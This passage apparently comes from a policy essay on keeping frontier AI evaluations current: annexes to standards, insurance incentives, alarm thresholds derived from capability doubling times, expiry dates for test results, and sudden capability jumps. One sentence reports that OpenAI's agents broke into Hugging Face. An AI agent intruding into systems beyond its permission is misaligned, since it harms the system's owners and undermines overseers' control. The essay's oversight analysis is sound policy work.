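The method is poorly suited to biology, because a model that passed a test by designing a new pathogen would have created the danger the testers wanted to measure. Even in hacking, testers need easier tasks to rule out a dangerous ability.

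Sarma and colleagues suggest renewing the supply of tasks with benchmarks that add new questions every month and programs that generate tasks during the test. Generated tasks are easy to produce, but those from one template may all test the same skill.

### A slow standard with a fast annex

A formal standard could describe how to test and leave the choice of tests to an annex that a smaller body revises. The main text, which might still take ISO's full 36 months, would require developers to say what ability they are measuring, work hard on elicitation, and retest after important changes. The annex would list the tests that currently count as adequate for each danger. If the smaller body updated the annex every three months, a new test would wait six weeks on average to be added, plus the time needed to check it.

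The EU's Code of Practice and developers' own policies already contain much of the main text. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies, and those policies could all refer to the same annex.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) also concerns process. It acknowledges that progress in AI has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing the most capable systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. This implies that a test just before release can come too late. AISI wants to work with the industry on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and does not seek to make any of it mandatory.

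Informal guidance can also be slow. The NAAIMES network dates from 2024 and has ten members. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. An annex would need maintainers who could update it without waiting for every member to agree.

Companies might press those keepers to make the tests easier. One safeguard would be to let the keepers add a harder test at a single meeting, but require them to publish their reasons and take comments before they remove a test or relax a pass mark.

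Adding tests quickly could also let in faulty ones, such as SWE-bench Pro. A new test could therefore be provisional at first. A pass would count as a warning, but nobody could use a failure to clear the model until outsiders had audited the test.

### What insurers could demand

Insurers could spread new tests without a change in testing law. An insurer that covers a developer against legal claims could require up-to-date testing as a condition of the policy and revise the condition at each yearly renewal. Insurers, who would collect premiums, and companies that sell tests or certificates would gain the most, so their support for the idea is weak evidence that it would work.

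The main difficulty is that the insurer's loss is limited, while the harm from a catastrophe may not be. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion, a catastrophe would do $100 billion of harm, and better testing would reduce its yearly probability from 2% to 1%. The testing would save the insurer $10 million a year in expected payments, but it would reduce the expected harm to society by $1 billion a year. The insurer would have no financial reason to insist on testing that cost more than $10 million a year.

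Lawmakers could narrow this gap by requiring more cover, though no insurer could cover an unlimited loss. Insurers also need developers to be legally liable, and the British committee lists liability and redress among the gaps it identifies. An insurer with no record of past AI disasters might still ask for whichever standard was already well known, which could be outdated. Insurance seems better suited to frequent, moderate losses, such as when an agent damages a customer's files, than to harm from AI help with weapons.

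### Setting the alarm early

Some delay would remain even if all these remedies worked, so people have to start responding before models reach the level that worries them. Suppose officials want new safeguards in place before models can complete 40-hour hacking tasks, and the safeguards take eight months to prepare. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, it will double twice in that time, so officials have to start when models can complete 10-hour tasks.

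In general, if X is the limit, L the time the response takes and D the doubling time, the alarm should go off at

X × 2^(−L/D)

This is the earlier growth formula in reverse. L should include any wait for the next test. If evaluators test models every three months, a model could pass the alarm level just after a test, so the full delay could be 11 months. The alarm level then has to be set at about 6 hours.

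A margin also makes measurement easier. METR could not reliably tell officials that a model had reached a 40-hour time horizon, but it could give a usable estimate for a horizon of around 10 hours. OpenAI's precautionary High rating for ChatGPT agent in biology was a similar, though rough, margin.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, D. AISI's original eight-month estimate for hacking tasks would have set the alarm at 20 hours. At its revised figure of 4.7 months, models would reach 40 hours more than three months before the safeguards were ready, and about 65 hours by the time they were. It is safer to use the shortest doubling time the evidence reasonably supports.

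Limits on computing power can distort the measurements too. For its estimates, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that without this limit the newest models would have succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. AISI later found that raising such limits also changes how fast the best models appear to improve. A warning based on a tightly limited test may therefore come late.

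Early alarms will sometimes be false, and restricting a safe model does harm, as the June 2026 episode showed. But an alarm can prompt preparations without restricting anything. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues take this approach to the automation of AI research. They want thresholds for severe risk and better government expertise in place early, and they favour measures that cost little or bring benefits even if the danger never appears. Building a harder test and hiring people to run it would meet that condition better than switching off a model.

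### When a result should expire

The same reasoning gives a test result an expiry date. If the best model can now complete tasks of h hours, the time left before officials have to start responding is

D × log₂(X/h) − L

With the original numbers, a model at 5 hours is three doublings, or 12 months, from the 40-hour limit. The response takes eight months, so the model's test result should expire after four months. A result of 1 hour 15 minutes could last a year. A result of 10 hours, the alarm level, leaves no time before the response must start.

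In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) argue more generally that organisations must keep renewing the evidence behind a decision and should settle beforehand how much confidence the decision requires. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not test whether organisations that follow it make better decisions.

Some events should end a result's validity sooner. The EU's Code already lists events that trigger an update to a safety report, including improvements in evaluation methods. OpenAI uses a change in access as a trigger. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company published this description of its own practice four months after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

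Sarma and colleagues propose triggers for national planning, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. These triggers are concrete, but someone has to be able to detect when they have been met. METR's suite has no tasks that long, so evaluators could not use it to show that a model had reached the first trigger.

Expiry dates might lead people to rerun an exhausted test and get the same false reassurance. To prevent this, stronger safeguards should apply by default once a result expires, until someone produces evidence from an adequate test. This would give developers a reason to help build one. Retesting need not overwhelm evaluators, because under the formula results for weak models last longer and most retests are of models near the limit.

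### A sudden jump defeats the margin

These formulas assume steady growth, but a single new model can jump the whole margin between the alarm and the limit. In the example, allowing eight months to respond puts the alarm at 10 hours, a quarter of the 40-hour limit. If the best model is at 9 hours and the next one reaches 45, it passes the alarm and the limit on the same day, and officials get none of the eight months they need. A jump from 9 hours to 30 would leave them about seven weeks.

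Mythos Preview had ten times as many successes on ExploitGym as Claude Opus 4.6. That may reflect a tenfold jump in time horizon, although a count of successes does not translate directly into hours. Officials could allow for a jump of that size by lowering the alarm threshold from 10 hours to one. But Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, and an alarm that every leading model sets off does not help officials decide when to act.

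Measuring the separate steps of a dangerous task may be more useful. In the earlier example of a 30-step exploit, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the exploit in only 4% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in 21%. Testers who measure the steps can see the ability developing while the model still finishes almost no exploits. ExploitBench similarly scores partial progress.

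Sarma and colleagues recommend watching several indicators at once for breaks in the trend, including time horizons, private benchmarks and researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them. But if a single training run raises a model's success rate on each step from 85% to 99%, tests of earlier models will give little warning. The developer would have to test the model repeatedly during training and hold it back when the jump appeared.
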